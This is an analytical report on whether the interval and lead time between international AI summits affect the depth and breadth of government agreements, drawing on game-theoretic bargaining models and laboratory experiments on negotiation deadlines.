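# How the timing and frequency of international AI summits affect what governments agree

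## The AI summits, their dates and what counts as agreement

Since November 2023, governments have met at a series of international summits on artificial intelligence (AI). The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park, followed by South Korea in Seoul, France in Paris and India in New Delhi. Switzerland will host the next in Geneva in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. Heads of government and ministers attend, along with AI companies, international organisations, academics and civil society groups. The governments usually issue a joint declaration, and at Seoul a group of companies also made its own promises. The summits initially focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, but have since covered many other topics, including the future of work and economic development.

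The gap between summits has grown from under seven months to sixteen. Each host picks its own date, so nobody planned this increase. Whether timing affects what governments agree is therefore a practical question for every future host, but it is hard to answer.

### How the series runs

The AI summits have no founding treaty, charter, permanent secretariat or fixed timetable. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes them as a forum for dialogue and consensus-building that lacks the decision-making authority of the United Nations. The host chooses the topics, sends out the invitations and finds the staff. Sherpas, the officials who act for their heads of government, negotiate the summit's text. According to the memo, a prominent host helps them because a leader who has staked some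 prestige on the event gives them something to bargain with. An update eighteen months later under the same title (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) found that governance was still informal, the agenda still changed with the host, and each host still improvised a secretariat.

Switzerland's path to the 2027 summit suggests that a country becomes host by volunteering and coming to an understanding with the host before it. In June 2025 the Federal Council, the Swiss executive, said it intended to hold a summit in Geneva and told two ministries to start preparing with India, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). It had the money in place by late January 2026, but the final decision would be made at the New Delhi summit, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo's *Switzerland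 to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that President Guy Parmelin made the formal announcement there on 19 February, in the presence of the Indian prime minister, and that the Emirates would host in 2028. The host also pays for the summit. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and names Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as the delegate in charge.

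### Dates, intervals and lead times

Three terms describe the schedule. The interval is the time between the opening days of two successive summits. Cadence is how often and how regularly the summits in a series take place. Lead time is the time between the public announcement of a summit and its opening.

| Summit | Host | Opening day | Interval since the previous opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | 1 November 2023 | – |
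| Seoul | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | 21 May 2024 | 202 days |
| Paris | France | 10 February 2025 | 265 days |
| New Delhi | India | 16 February 2026 | 371 days |
| Geneva | Switzerland | 21 June 2027 | 490 days |
| To follow | United Arab Emirates | 2028 | – |

The first two dates come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* of summits that dealt with AI. The Paris date comes from *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies. The table's New Delhi dates, 16 to 20 February, come from an agency report in Rediff, *Switzerland to Host 2027 Global AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). ITU had earlier expected 19 and 20 February, and the heads of state met on the 19th. Counting from that day would move two of the intervals by three days and change nothing else. The Geneva date comes from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit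 2027* (2026).

Each interval between summits is longer than the one before, and the latest is nearly two and a half times the first. In January 2025 Velasco and colleagues described a summit roughly every six months as current practice, and as a deliberate trade-off between responding quickly and having the capacity to prepare. The schedule was already slipping by then. Paris opened almost nine months after Seoul, so only the first interval was close to six months. The trend may not continue. A summit in the Emirates would have to open after 23 October 2028 for the next interval to be longer again. If it opened in early 2028, that interval would be less than half as long as the latest one.

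Lead time has grown too, though the size of the increase depends on which announcement is counted. The British government made its plan public on 7 June 2023, by ITU's dating, 147 days before the summit opened. Switzerland stated its intention to host 726 days before the Geneva opening and made its formal announcement in New Delhi 487 days before. The exact dates became public only on 6 July 2026, 350 days before the opening, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported. The New Delhi announcement is probably the fairest match for the British one, because in both cases a government publicly committed to hosting. On that count, Geneva has more than three times the preparation time that Bletchley had.

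The interval between summits determines how soon governments meet again and how much intersessional work (expert or official work between two high-level meetings) can happen in the meantime. Lead time determines how long each host has to prepare. In this series the two have mostly moved in the same direction, but they don't have to. A series could meet every six months and still name its hosts two years ahead.

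### The other meetings on the calendar

Governments also talk about AI elsewhere, mostly on steadier schedules.

| Meeting | Rhythm | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| G7 leaders' summit | Yearly, in June | 13–15 June 2024; 16–17 June 2025; 15–17 June 2026 |
| G20 leaders' summit | Yearly, in the later part of the year | 9–10 September 2023; 18 November 2024; late 2025 |
| AI for Good Global Summit | Yearly, in Geneva | 7–10 July 2026; 21–25 June 2027 |
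| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Yearly, alternating between Geneva and New York | 6–7 July 2026 (Geneva); 3–4 May 2027 (New York) |

The G7 is a group of seven large advanced economies, and the G20 is a wider group of major economies. AI is one item among many at both, but the Council of the EU lists a passage on AI from each of their recent summits. G7 summits are more evenly spaced than the AI summits, and their last two intervals were 368 and 364 days.

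AI for Good is ITU's annual conference and technology fair. Together with a second digital forum in the same week, it drew more than 12,000 participants from 177 countries in 2026, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). Switzerland plans to hold its 2027 summit back-to-back with AI for Good (NDTV, 2026), and the Social Science Research Council's *2027 AI for Good Global Summit* lists the fair as opening on the same day as the summit. The existing event therefore seems to have had some influence on the summit's date, separate from any judgment about how long negotiators need.

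The newest forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is close to the opposite of the summit series in form. Its timetable is set by a UN General Assembly resolution passed in August, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution provides for an annual meeting of up to two days, names the larger events that the first two meetings will accompany, and limits the subject to non-military AI. It also created a scientific panel of 40 members, who must present a report at each Dialogue. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, which lists New York as the location of the second.

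That second Dialogue has a harder task than the first, which only had to produce a summary by its two co-chairs. The co-chairs of the second must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priority areas for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) places that review in September 2027. The two co-chairs took up their posts on 16 October 2026, which gives them 199 days. Their meeting ends less than seven weeks before the Geneva summit opens, and many of the same foreign ministries will have to prepare for both. This timetable is provisional, since the General Assembly may reconsider the Dialogue's terms at the September review.

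### Depth and breadth

Governments at a summit nearly always agree on something, so the number of declarations is a poor measure of success. Depth and breadth are more useful measures. Depth is how much an agreement requires its parties to do that they would not have done otherwise. Breadth is how many states and companies accept it and how many subjects it covers.

Two promises from the summits show the difference in depth. At Bletchley, in the Council of the EU's paraphrase, governments committed to global cooperation in managing the risks of AI. At Seoul, ITU reports, sixteen AI developers promised to publish, before the Paris summit, their frameworks for dealing with severe risks. It is hard to see how a government could break the first promise, since holding one more meeting would arguably keep it. The Seoul promise specifies who must act, what they must produce and by when, so anyone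 could check online on the opening day in Paris whether the developers had kept it.

Precise wording is only a clue to depth, however, because the same clause can be deep for some signatories and shallow for others. Signing at Seoul required almost nothing new from a company that already had such a framework or was about to publish one, but months of work from a company that had never written one. Vague texts can also have more effect than their wording suggests, because a loose declaration may give a ministry the political cover to set up something new at home. Measuring depth properly would mean knowing what each party would have done without an agreement. Nobody can observe that, but analysts can check whether a text contains a named actor, a definite act and a date.

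Compliance, meaning whether a party later did what it had promised, is a separate matter. A forum may have an excellent compliance record because its parties made only shallow promises, which are easy to keep.

Breadth is in some ways easier to measure than depth. The EU and fewer than thirty countries agreed to the Bletchley text, while 163 delegations attended the first UN Dialogue. But a delegation can attend without accepting a text, and a long list of topics can hide the fact that the parties agreed on none of them in any detail. Broader agreements also tend to be shallower. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that universal membership gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it harder to get past the lowest common denominator. The same trade-off can occur within a single summit. At Seoul, only the EU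 and ten countries agreed to the more concrete task of launching a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced systems.

### Why the effect of timing is hard to isolate

The causal question is whether the same governments, with the same host and agenda, would have signed a deeper or broader agreement if they had met three months earlier, six months later, or with twice the lead time.

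The timing of summits could help or hinder agreement. Velasco and colleagues hold that predictable meetings strengthen commitment, especially when each builds on the results of the last. They also warn that summits in quick succession, without enough preparation or administrative support, may become repetitive and empty, and that poorer countries struggle to keep up with them. Based on the record up to January 2025, they call the regular cadence "essential" for turning early discussions into firm commitments. Two summits and the one interval between them are limited evidence for that claim. Their memo also includes other possible explanations: the first hosts had unusual expertise in the safety of advanced AI, and the heads of state in Britain and France put determined effort into their summits. Either could have produced the same results on a different schedule.

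Two more summits have taken place since, but they have not made the inference much safer. Four summits give only three intervals. Even if the depth of agreement had fallen at every step as the intervals grew, chance alone would produce that perfect match one time in six, because three items can be ranked in only six orders. Worse, the intervals have only increased, so they match anything else that has risen or fallen steadily since 2023 just as well. This could be the capability of AI systems, the number of competing forums or the novelty of the subject for heads of government.

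Much besides the date changed abruptly between summits. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI*, from a digital policy observatory, sums up the agendas as existential risk at Bletchley, innovation and security at Seoul, economic and societal impact in Paris, and development and inclusion in New Delhi. Because each host brought its own agenda, the record has no summits with the same agenda but different dates to compare. Britain also elected a new government between Seoul and Paris, and the United States changed president three weeks before the Paris summit opened.

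Long gaps between summits and weak agreements might also share a cause, without either causing the other. Governments that have become less willing to make demanding promises have less reason to meet again soon, and they will sign weaker texts when they do. A host's choice of date can mislead in a similar way if ambitious hosts give themselves more time.

The Geneva summit will add a fourth interval between summits, but it will do little to separate the effect of timing from other influences. It follows the longest gap so far, its host has had far more time to prepare than the first host had, and it is the first summit since the UN Dialogue held its inaugural session in July 2026. If its declaration is unusually strong or weak, any of these facts could explain it, as could Switzerland's role as host.

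## What theories of bargaining and repeated cooperation predict

Four summits are too few to separate the effect of timing from other influences, so it helps to work out what effect timing should have before examining the record. Economists who study climate agreements have a similar problem. In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) counts the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement as two data points, too few to learn much from, and uses simple models instead. Such models leave out most of what happens at a summit, but they show which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

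### How soon a broken promise gets an answer

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two governments each promise to hold back new frontier AI models until a public body has tested them. Both are better off if both keep the promise than if neither does, but each does best if its own companies release models while the other's wait. If they face this choice only once, each will break the promise, whatever it expects the other to do.

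Repetition changes the calculation, because a government that cheats today can lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. Six quantities describe the choice:

- R is the reward, meaning what a government gets each year while both keep the promise.
- T is the temptation, meaning what it gets each year while it cheats and the other still complies.
- P is the punishment, meaning what each gets per year once both have stopped complying.
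- Δ is the time it takes the other side to see a breach and answer it.
- r is the rate at which a government discounts the future.
- δ, which equals e^(−rΔ), is the weight it gives today to a benefit that lies Δ away.

T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. Suppose that any breach ends cooperation for good. A cheating government then gets T until the other side answers, and P from then on. Weighting each stretch of time by how much the government cares about it, cheating is worth (1 − δ)T + δP a year, and keeping the promise is worth R. Keeping it is at least as good when

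δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same condition in different notation for two states enforcing an agreement. He treats Δ as a measure of how well they can monitor each other.

Suppose T = 6, R = 3 and P = 1, which puts the threshold at 0.6, and that governments value a payoff half as much for each year it is delayed. That discount is steep, but it would fit a government that saw a 50% chance of losing office within a year and cared about nothing after that. Suppose too that governments discover and respond to breaches only at the next summit. A government that timed its breach to delay the response would cheat the day after a summit closed, so Δ is roughly the whole interval between summits.

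The four intervals in the AI summit series, 202, 265, 371 and 490 days, give δ of about 0.68, 0.605, 0.49 and 0.39. The promise holds only for the first two, because the break-even interval is 269 days, four days longer than the gap between Seoul and Paris. With a 202-day interval, cheating is worth about 2.6 a year, compared with 3 for compliance. With a 371-day interval, cheating is worth 3.5, so the promise fails.

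These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured T, R or P for an AI declaration. The result also depends heavily on the discount rate. If each year of delay reduced a payoff's weight by only a tenth, the break-even interval would be almost five years, and all four gaps would be well below it. The same payoffs give the following results for summits held at regular intervals.

| Interval | δ if the future loses half its weight each year | Cooperation fails if the future's yearly loss of weight exceeds |
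|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.71 | 64% |
| One year | 0.50 | 40% |
| Two years | 0.25 | 23% |

So a six-monthly series could sustain this promise among quite impatient governments, while a two-yearly one would need patient ones.

The weakest assumption is that nothing happens between summits. Governments can learn of breaches from their embassies and intelligence services, and from journalists who report on AI companies. If officials noticed a breach and responded within a month, δ would be about 0.94 whether summits were six months or two years apart. The frequency of summits therefore affects enforcement only when breaches are discovered at the summit, or when other governments wait until then to respond. Otherwise, a public register of promises could help enforcement as much as an extra summit, and would probably cost much less.

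### Frequent reviews with poor information

The condition also assumes that governments can tell who has complied, which they often can't. A government may report that it "strengthened" its oversight of AI, and outsiders may see only a few ambiguous signs of whether it did.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares three changes to a repeated partnership: a lower interest rate, a shorter period over which the partners hold their actions fixed, and a shorter lag before they receive accumulated information. With perfect monitoring, the three changes are equivalent. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate still makes cooperation easier, but the other two changes make it harder when the interest rate is already low.

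In an invented example, a reviewer reports on each government every six months. A government that complies still gets a bad report a fifth of the time, and a government that cheats gets a bad report half the time. If the others retaliate after every bad report, a government that complies all year has a 36% chance of suffering retaliation at least once. If they instead meet once a year and retaliate only after two bad reports, that chance falls to 4%. A government that cheats all year has a 25% chance of suffering retaliation under the yearly rule, so two bad reports are much stronger evidence of cheating than one.

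Cheats escape retaliation more often under the yearly rule. Under the half-yearly rule, the same government would have had a 75% chance of facing it. The yearly rule can still deter that government, but only if the retaliation is severe and the government cares enough about the future to fear it. Waiting longer soon stops helping. If governments met every two years and required four bad reports in a row before retaliating, a persistent cheat would face retaliation about 6% of the time, and it is hard to think of a response to a broken AI promise that would deter anyone at those odds.

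*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine and colleagues, 1994) gives conditions under which sufficiently patient players can sustain practically any mutually beneficial outcome despite imperfect signals of each other's actions. The central condition is that public evidence must distinguish one player's deviation from another's. A promise that a named company will publish a named document meets this condition much better than a promise to "promote safe AI together", where a poor result looks the same whoever shirked. More specific wording may therefore help enforcement more than another meeting in the same year.

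### Holding out for better terms

Governments have to agree on terms before they can keep or break them. Fearon argues that almost every attempt at international cooperation starts with this bargaining problem, because there are many possible agreements and the parties rank them differently.

In his model, two states choose between two possible deals. Both states would rather have either deal than none, but each prefers a different one. Both hold out until one gives way, and in the meantime they go without the benefits of cooperation. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Once one state concedes, the repeated prisoner's dilemma begins on the agreed terms.

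The more the states care about the future, the easier it is to enforce either deal. But the better deal is then worth more, because its advantages count for longer, and a few months' delay matters less. Both states hold out for longer. If they don't settle at once, the average delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

One state gets x each year from the deal it prefers and y from the other deal, while the other state gets 1 − x or 1 − y. c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without an agreement. The discount rate r is in the denominator, so halving it doubles the wait.

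Impatient states negotiate agreements more quickly, but their promises are harder to enforce. In Fearon's numerical example, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and the states discount the future by 10% a year. Even in the slowest equilibrium of the game, they reach agreement within a year about 63% of the time. With a discount rate of 5%, they do so only 39% of the time, and the average delay rises from one year to two. At the much steeper rate in the summit example, the same states would settle in about 53 days on average, provided that either deal would still hold.

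Fearon warns that states may bargain harder when an international regime leads them to expect a long future of dealings on the same subject, so a permanent, regular series of summits may not help governments agree. He expects states to settle faster when the gains from cooperation will last only a short time, and gives the example of central banks that intervene together to stabilise a currency. By the same reasoning, governments should find it easier to agree on one round of joint model testing than on the voting rules of a permanent testing body.

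In Fearon's model, states can settle on any day, so the length of the future is separate from the gap between summits. If states could settle only when their leaders met, a government that refused a deal would lose its benefits until the next summit. If it valued benefits half as much for each year of delay, it would lose 29% of a permanent deal's value by waiting when summits were six months apart, 50% when they were a year apart and 75% when they were two years apart. Rarer summits would put more pressure on governments to finish the text, but they would also leave more time to break it without a response. Sherpas who keep negotiating between summits weaken the pressure to finish, because they don't need to wait for the next one.

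A deadline helps only if the parties believe it will hold. Fearon's evidence comes from talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), where negotiators' self-imposed deadlines did little to draw out their final offers. In the Kennedy Round, the key concessions came in May 1967, just before the US government's negotiating authority from Congress expired. In the Uruguay Round, negotiators missed even this kind of deadline three times while the United States and the European Community fought over farm subsidies. The 1990 deadline may have been less believable because the law allowed an extension.

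An AI summit's opening day is a fairly credible deadline for having some text to publish, because heads of government are about to arrive. It is a much weaker deadline for settling a real disagreement, because negotiators can replace the disputed clause with a vaguer one and there will probably be another summit. Laboratory experiments can test more directly how people behave as a deadline approaches.

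Fearon also argues that when states don't expect any deal to be enforceable, they have little reason to fight over its terms. They may discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign vague agreements for other political purposes, or not negotiate at all. Quick agreement on a declaration may therefore be a bad sign, if governments gave way only because they never expected anyone to hold them to it.

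When more than two governments negotiate, each is also under pressure to settle because the others may reach a deal without it. Fearon notes that France and Germany used this threat against Britain in the Single European Act negotiations by raising the prospect of their own free trade area. Subgroups can form at the AI summits too, as when a smaller group launched the network of AI safety institutes at Seoul. But exclusion worries a government only if membership brings something it wants, such as test results or access to models.

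Regular meetings can also make bargaining easier. Earlier deals become precedents that narrow the range of plausible terms, and a breakdown does more political harm when it also damages an established forum. This is perhaps the best theoretical argument for meeting at regular intervals. The AI summits have benefited less from this than they could have, because each host has changed the agenda, and a compromise about testing frontier models offers little guidance on jobs or development.

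The holding-out result may not hold for summits, however, because Fearon's model allows only two possible deals, while sherpas can settle almost any difference with compromise wording. When both sides know each other's costs and can make any offer, standard bargaining models usually predict immediate agreement. Delay is possible if the sides are unsure how badly the other needs a deal, but the theory then allows several outcomes.

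### Why good compliance may mean little

Checking whether governments do what they promised at a summit can mislead, because they may have promised only what was easy. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to rehearsals have harmed her district's orchestras. She counts wrong notes at fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a district without cuts, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music.

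States also choose what to promise, and they seldom work hard to negotiate agreements they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore consider an agreement's depth and show that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and give the next period 95% of the weight of the current one. To sustain a tariff cut of 5%, they must be ready to punish a cheat for two periods. Even if they punish a cheat forever, the deepest cut they can sustain is 37.19%. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits of the agreement.

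The summit example gives the same result. If an easier promise replaces the promise to delay new models, so that T is 2.5 and R is 2, with P still at 1, the threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.33 and all four summit intervals pass. As summits became less frequent, governments that understood this would sign the easier promise and keep it rather than sign the demanding one and break it. A summit series could lose most of its depth this way and still have a perfect compliance record, so compliance scores alone can't show whether less frequent summits have done harm.

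Downs and colleagues argued against what they call the managerial school, whose best-known members are the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes. Managerialists hold that states mostly intend to comply with treaties. They attribute most failures to ambiguous treaty texts, limited capacity, or social and economic changes outside states' control, and they recommend consultation, technical help and openness as remedies.

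The two sides would favor different summit schedules. If governments break their commitments on purpose, the schedule should shorten the time before others respond. If they fall short because they lack staff and expertise, frequent working meetings could still help, but a new set of promises every six months would only add to their backlog. A ministry with three AI specialists, for example, may do better with deadlines two years apart and someone to call for help between them.

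Oil pollution from tankers offers some evidence on this dispute. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime tried to limit how much oil ships discharged at sea, with little success. In 1978, governments agreed to require special ballast tanks instead. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and reduced the room for cargo. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the equipment, which supports the managerial case for openness. But ports could also detain ships that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator around $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues stress the detention, and it seems unlikely that inspection alone would have persuaded so many owners. An AI summit can ask for commitments that outsiders can check, but it has no penalty comparable to detention.

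Downs and colleagues themselves accept that some deep agreements have needed little enforcement, and that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. A serious AI accident might do more to deepen the next declaration than any change to the summit schedule.

### Promises with an expiry date

Governments may hesitate to make a far-reaching commitment because they don't know what its effects will be. A rule on model testing could cost one country's industry far more than another's, and governments may not know whose industry will bear more of the cost until the rule has been in force for a while. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models agreements in which states learn from experience how the gains are divided.

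In the basic version of the model, two cautious states can sign one agreement for two periods, or sign for one period and then renegotiate. Renegotiating lets them correct a lopsided division of the gains, but it takes effort. The more uncertain they are about the agreement's effects, the more attractive the shorter deal becomes. Noise makes it less attractive, because if so much else is changing that the states can't tell what the agreement did, they will learn too little to make renegotiating worth the effort.

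Koremenos's main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the book *Networked Nonproliferation*, America's European allies demanded its original 25-year limit because they worried about how the treaty would affect their security and economies. The parties also held review conferences every few years. In Koremenos's account, some of the early fears, such as that the treaty would obstruct European integration, turned out to be groundless. In a later article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, she tested a related model on a random sample of international agreements. States were more likely to limit an agreement's duration when uncertainty was high and they were averse to risk, and less likely when doing so was costly.

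Frontier AI involves a lot of both uncertainty and noise, so the model doesn't identify one ideal interval. Six months is probably too short to learn what a new testing rule has done, since agencies may still be hiring the people to apply it. A year could be enough to judge a narrow promise with a measurable result. Two years would produce more evidence, but AI systems might have changed so much by then that the results described an earlier generation. Governments could also make a two-year promise and review the evidence after one year, much as the parties to the nuclear treaty combined a long term with more frequent reviews.

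Harstad shows that short agreements can also discourage investment in clean technology, because countries expect to renegotiate soon. A country with plenty of renewable energy can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will press it to accept a tighter limit. Expecting this, it builds less, and the short agreement can leave everyone worse off than no agreement at all. The best length balances this underinvestment against the difficulty of predicting what limits will make sense decades ahead.

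Similarly, if a government has already paid for a good AI testing institute, others at the next summit may expect it to test on their behalf. But Harstad's result depends on countries bargaining over real limits, and summit declarations have contained much weaker commitments. A ministry is unlikely to decide against hiring testers for fear of a tougher demand in six months, because the next declaration will probably be voluntary too.

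### Where the models fit summit declarations badly

The largest mismatch is in the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating, but a government that has promised to "cooperate on the risks of AI" gains almost nothing by breaking that promise. T, the payoff from cheating, is then close to R, the payoff from mutual cooperation, so the threshold is close to zero and the promise survives at any interval between summits. The enforcement model is therefore not useful for analysing the timing of such declarations. It becomes relevant when an agreement commits governments to something they would gain by avoiding, such as delaying a release or disclosing dangerous capabilities.

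The simple model's punishment, in which one breach ends cooperation forever, also fits AI summits poorly. Thirty governments would be unlikely to abandon their own safety testing because one of them had neglected its own, since they would mostly be hurting themselves. Managerialists make a similar point about treaties in general, arguing that retaliation often can't hit the violator without also hurting states that complied. Any realistic response at an AI summit would be milder, perhaps criticism or exclusion from shared research, and milder responses can support only less demanding promises.

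Governments can also change between summits. *Re-election and Renegotiation* (Buisseret and Bernhardt) models negotiations in which one government may lose the next election and its successor may not honour the deal. A leader with a four-year term would attend about eight summits if they were held every six months, four if they were held every year and two if they were held every two years, so less frequent summits give leaders fewer occasions to answer for promises they made themselves. A government may also sign in good faith and still be unable to make a developer comply.

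The models also assume that the stakes stay the same from one round to the next, which is doubtful for frontier AI. Fearon points out that retaliation may fail when the dealings in one round change the later balance of power, because the state that cheated may by then be strong enough to ignore it. If a country could gain a lasting lead by breaking a promise about its most capable systems, even a severe response at a summit sixteen months later could come too late. Governments would need to detect breaches of such promises within weeks, and summits could not plausibly be held that often.

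## Laboratory experiments on deadlines and time pressure

Laboratory researchers can give similar people the same dispute and change only the time they have to settle it, which nobody can do with summits. The participants are mostly students, the dispute is usually about money, and the time limit is a few minutes. Three outcomes in this work are easy to confuse: whether the parties agree, when they agree, and how good the agreement is for both of them. A shorter deadline can improve one of these and worsen another.

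### Why agreements bunch at the end

The deadline effect is the tendency of parties to settle just before a fixed date. In the best-known experiments on it, Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) found that agreements clustered in the last seconds of the allotted time. The clustering persisted even when changes to the set-up altered other parts of the outcome. *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (2019) notes in its summary of this literature that even complete information did little to speed up agreement. Litigants behave similarly. In one sample of court cases, 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% on the day itself.

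Suppose two people have ten minutes to divide $100 and get nothing if they fail. Waiting carries no penalty until time runs out, and a person who concedes early may do so unnecessarily, because the other might have been about to concede. An offer made in the last few seconds is an ultimatum. If one person proposes $70 for herself then, the other must choose between $30 and nothing. Both therefore have a reason to save their real offers for the end, and pairs that misjudge the final seconds get nothing. Knowing exactly what the other side stands to gain doesn't help much, because both still have a reason to wait.

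The effect weakens when delay reduces what the parties can gain. In *Deadline Effects in Sequential Bargaining* (2005), Güth, Levati and Maciejovsky found that people settled earlier when the sum shrank from one period to the next, and also when they took turns in the two roles. Sherpas seldom lose anything by waiting before a summit opens, so extra lead time alone probably won't make them settle the hardest clauses any sooner. They might settle sooner if disputed clauses dropped out of the draft on a set date before the summit.

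Slight uncertainty about when a deadline falls also seems to make agreement less likely. In "Timely Negotiations", an experiment presented at the Economic Science Association's *Who Gets What and Why* (2026), a conference session on bargaining, more negotiations failed under slightly uncertain deadlines than under fixed or very uncertain ones. In theory, uncertainty should help, because nobody can safely wait for the last second. Perhaps people facing slight uncertainty still aim for the last moment and miss it more often.

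The same team has registered a follow-up, *Bargaining and Deadlines* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2025). They planned for 384 participants to bargain over a price, either with exactly 90 seconds or with a deadline that falls at random up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 seconds later. A summit whose closing session might run over by a few hours looks more like the slightly uncertain deadline than the fixed one, though going from seconds to hours is a large step.

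### Agreement or deadlock

Older research suggests that time pressure helps people agree. Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998), in *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation*, pooled experiments that used different forms of time pressure. Negotiators under high pressure conceded and cooperated more than those under low pressure, and were more likely to reach agreement. Time pressure affected their behaviour less when the negotiation was complex, the opponent took a tough line or the deadline was further away. It also affected cooperation less when negotiators had incentives to perform well. Summit texts are complex, some governments take a tough line and leaders' reputations are at stake, so the average result probably overstates how much a deadline affects diplomats.

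A later experiment, run at Bilkent University in Turkey in 2014 and 2015, found the opposite. Its 360 student participants played department heads who had to divide a salary budget in pairs. They first took a general knowledge quiz, and they read in the instructions that the better performer had received two-thirds of the budget in the past. The better performer could therefore claim two-thirds, while the other could argue for equal shares. Each pair exchanged offers and messages on a screen, bargained only once and got nothing from the budget if they failed to agree.

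| | 10-minute limit | 90-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89 | 70 |
| Pairs that failed to agree | 4.5% | 31.4% |
| Average number of proposals per pair | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| Average time of agreement | 395 seconds | 78 seconds |
| Agreements in the last tenth of the time | 41% | 73% |
| Better performer's average share in agreements | 59% | 60% |

With a limit of 45 seconds, 38% of pairs failed to agree, though only 21 pairs faced that limit. Lack of time to type can't be the whole explanation, because pairs with 90 seconds still exchanged about five proposals. Opening demands were about equally far apart under both limits, and students who reached agreement conceded about as much under one as under the other. The shorter limit seemed to prevent more agreements when the opening demands were further apart, but the evidence for this was weaker.

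Of the 70 pairs with 90 seconds, 24 settled before the last five seconds, 24 settled during them and 22 never settled. With ten minutes, two-thirds of pairs settled before the last five seconds. The share that settled in the last five seconds was similar under both limits, at 34% with 90 seconds and 29% with ten minutes. The shorter limit therefore mainly reduced the share of pairs that settled early and increased the share that never settled.

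This experiment centered on a dispute over fairness, which may be why its result differs from the older average. Governments have similar disputes, for example over whether countries that build frontier AI should bear more of the cost of testing it. But a longer limit doesn't always help, even in newer studies. In experiments that gave pairs of people a fixed number of attempts to agree, pairs with more attempts conceded less and failed more often. Pairs also agreed just as often when they settled their whole plan in advance as when they made concessions step by step. The researchers concluded that committees can agree through concessions without repeatedly reconvening.

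Practice may reduce the effect of time pressure. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. In one experiment, responders under a tight time limit rejected about 60% of offers, compared with 20% without time pressure, but the difference disappeared when they played repeatedly. Some of the effect in single-round experiments may therefore come from inexperience, and sherpas have far more practice than first-time players.

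Evidence that a pause to reconsider helps people reach agreement is mixed. In *Cooling Off in Negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz ran a large online experiment that gave people 24 hours to think again about an ultimatum offer. The pause reduced rejections when people were bargaining over lottery tickets for several large prizes, but not when they were bargaining over cash. The lottery was meant to imitate high stakes, which makes it the closer match for a summit, but one positive result out of two is weak evidence for adding a night to the timetable.

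The form of an offer may be easier to change than the schedule. In "Timely Negotiations", negotiations failed less often when people could propose a range of acceptable prices. Reminders about equal sharing or the risks of delay didn't help. A sherpa can do something similar to offering a range by circulating two acceptable wordings of a clause, however close the summit is.

### How good the agreement is

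Experiments in which people divide a fixed budget can't show whether time pressure makes agreements worse, because every deal uses up the whole budget. Many real negotiations cover several issues, and De Dreu (2014) points out that negotiators can then create value for both sides. Suppose one government values a clause on testing frontier AI at 70 points and a clause on sharing computing power at 30, and another government has the opposite priorities. Each gets 50 points if they meet halfway on both clauses, but 70 if each gives way on the clause it cares less about. Researchers call the second kind of deal integrative. To find it, each government must learn what the other wants most, which takes time and some openness.

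Time pressure seems to lead negotiators to worse agreements. De Dreu's earlier *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (2003) reports two experiments that tested whether people in a hurry are less motivated to think systematically. If so, they should rely on rules of thumb when they make demands, and finish sooner with less integrative agreements. The results supported this. In the two-clause example, a hurried pair might settle for 50 points each and never find the deal worth 70.

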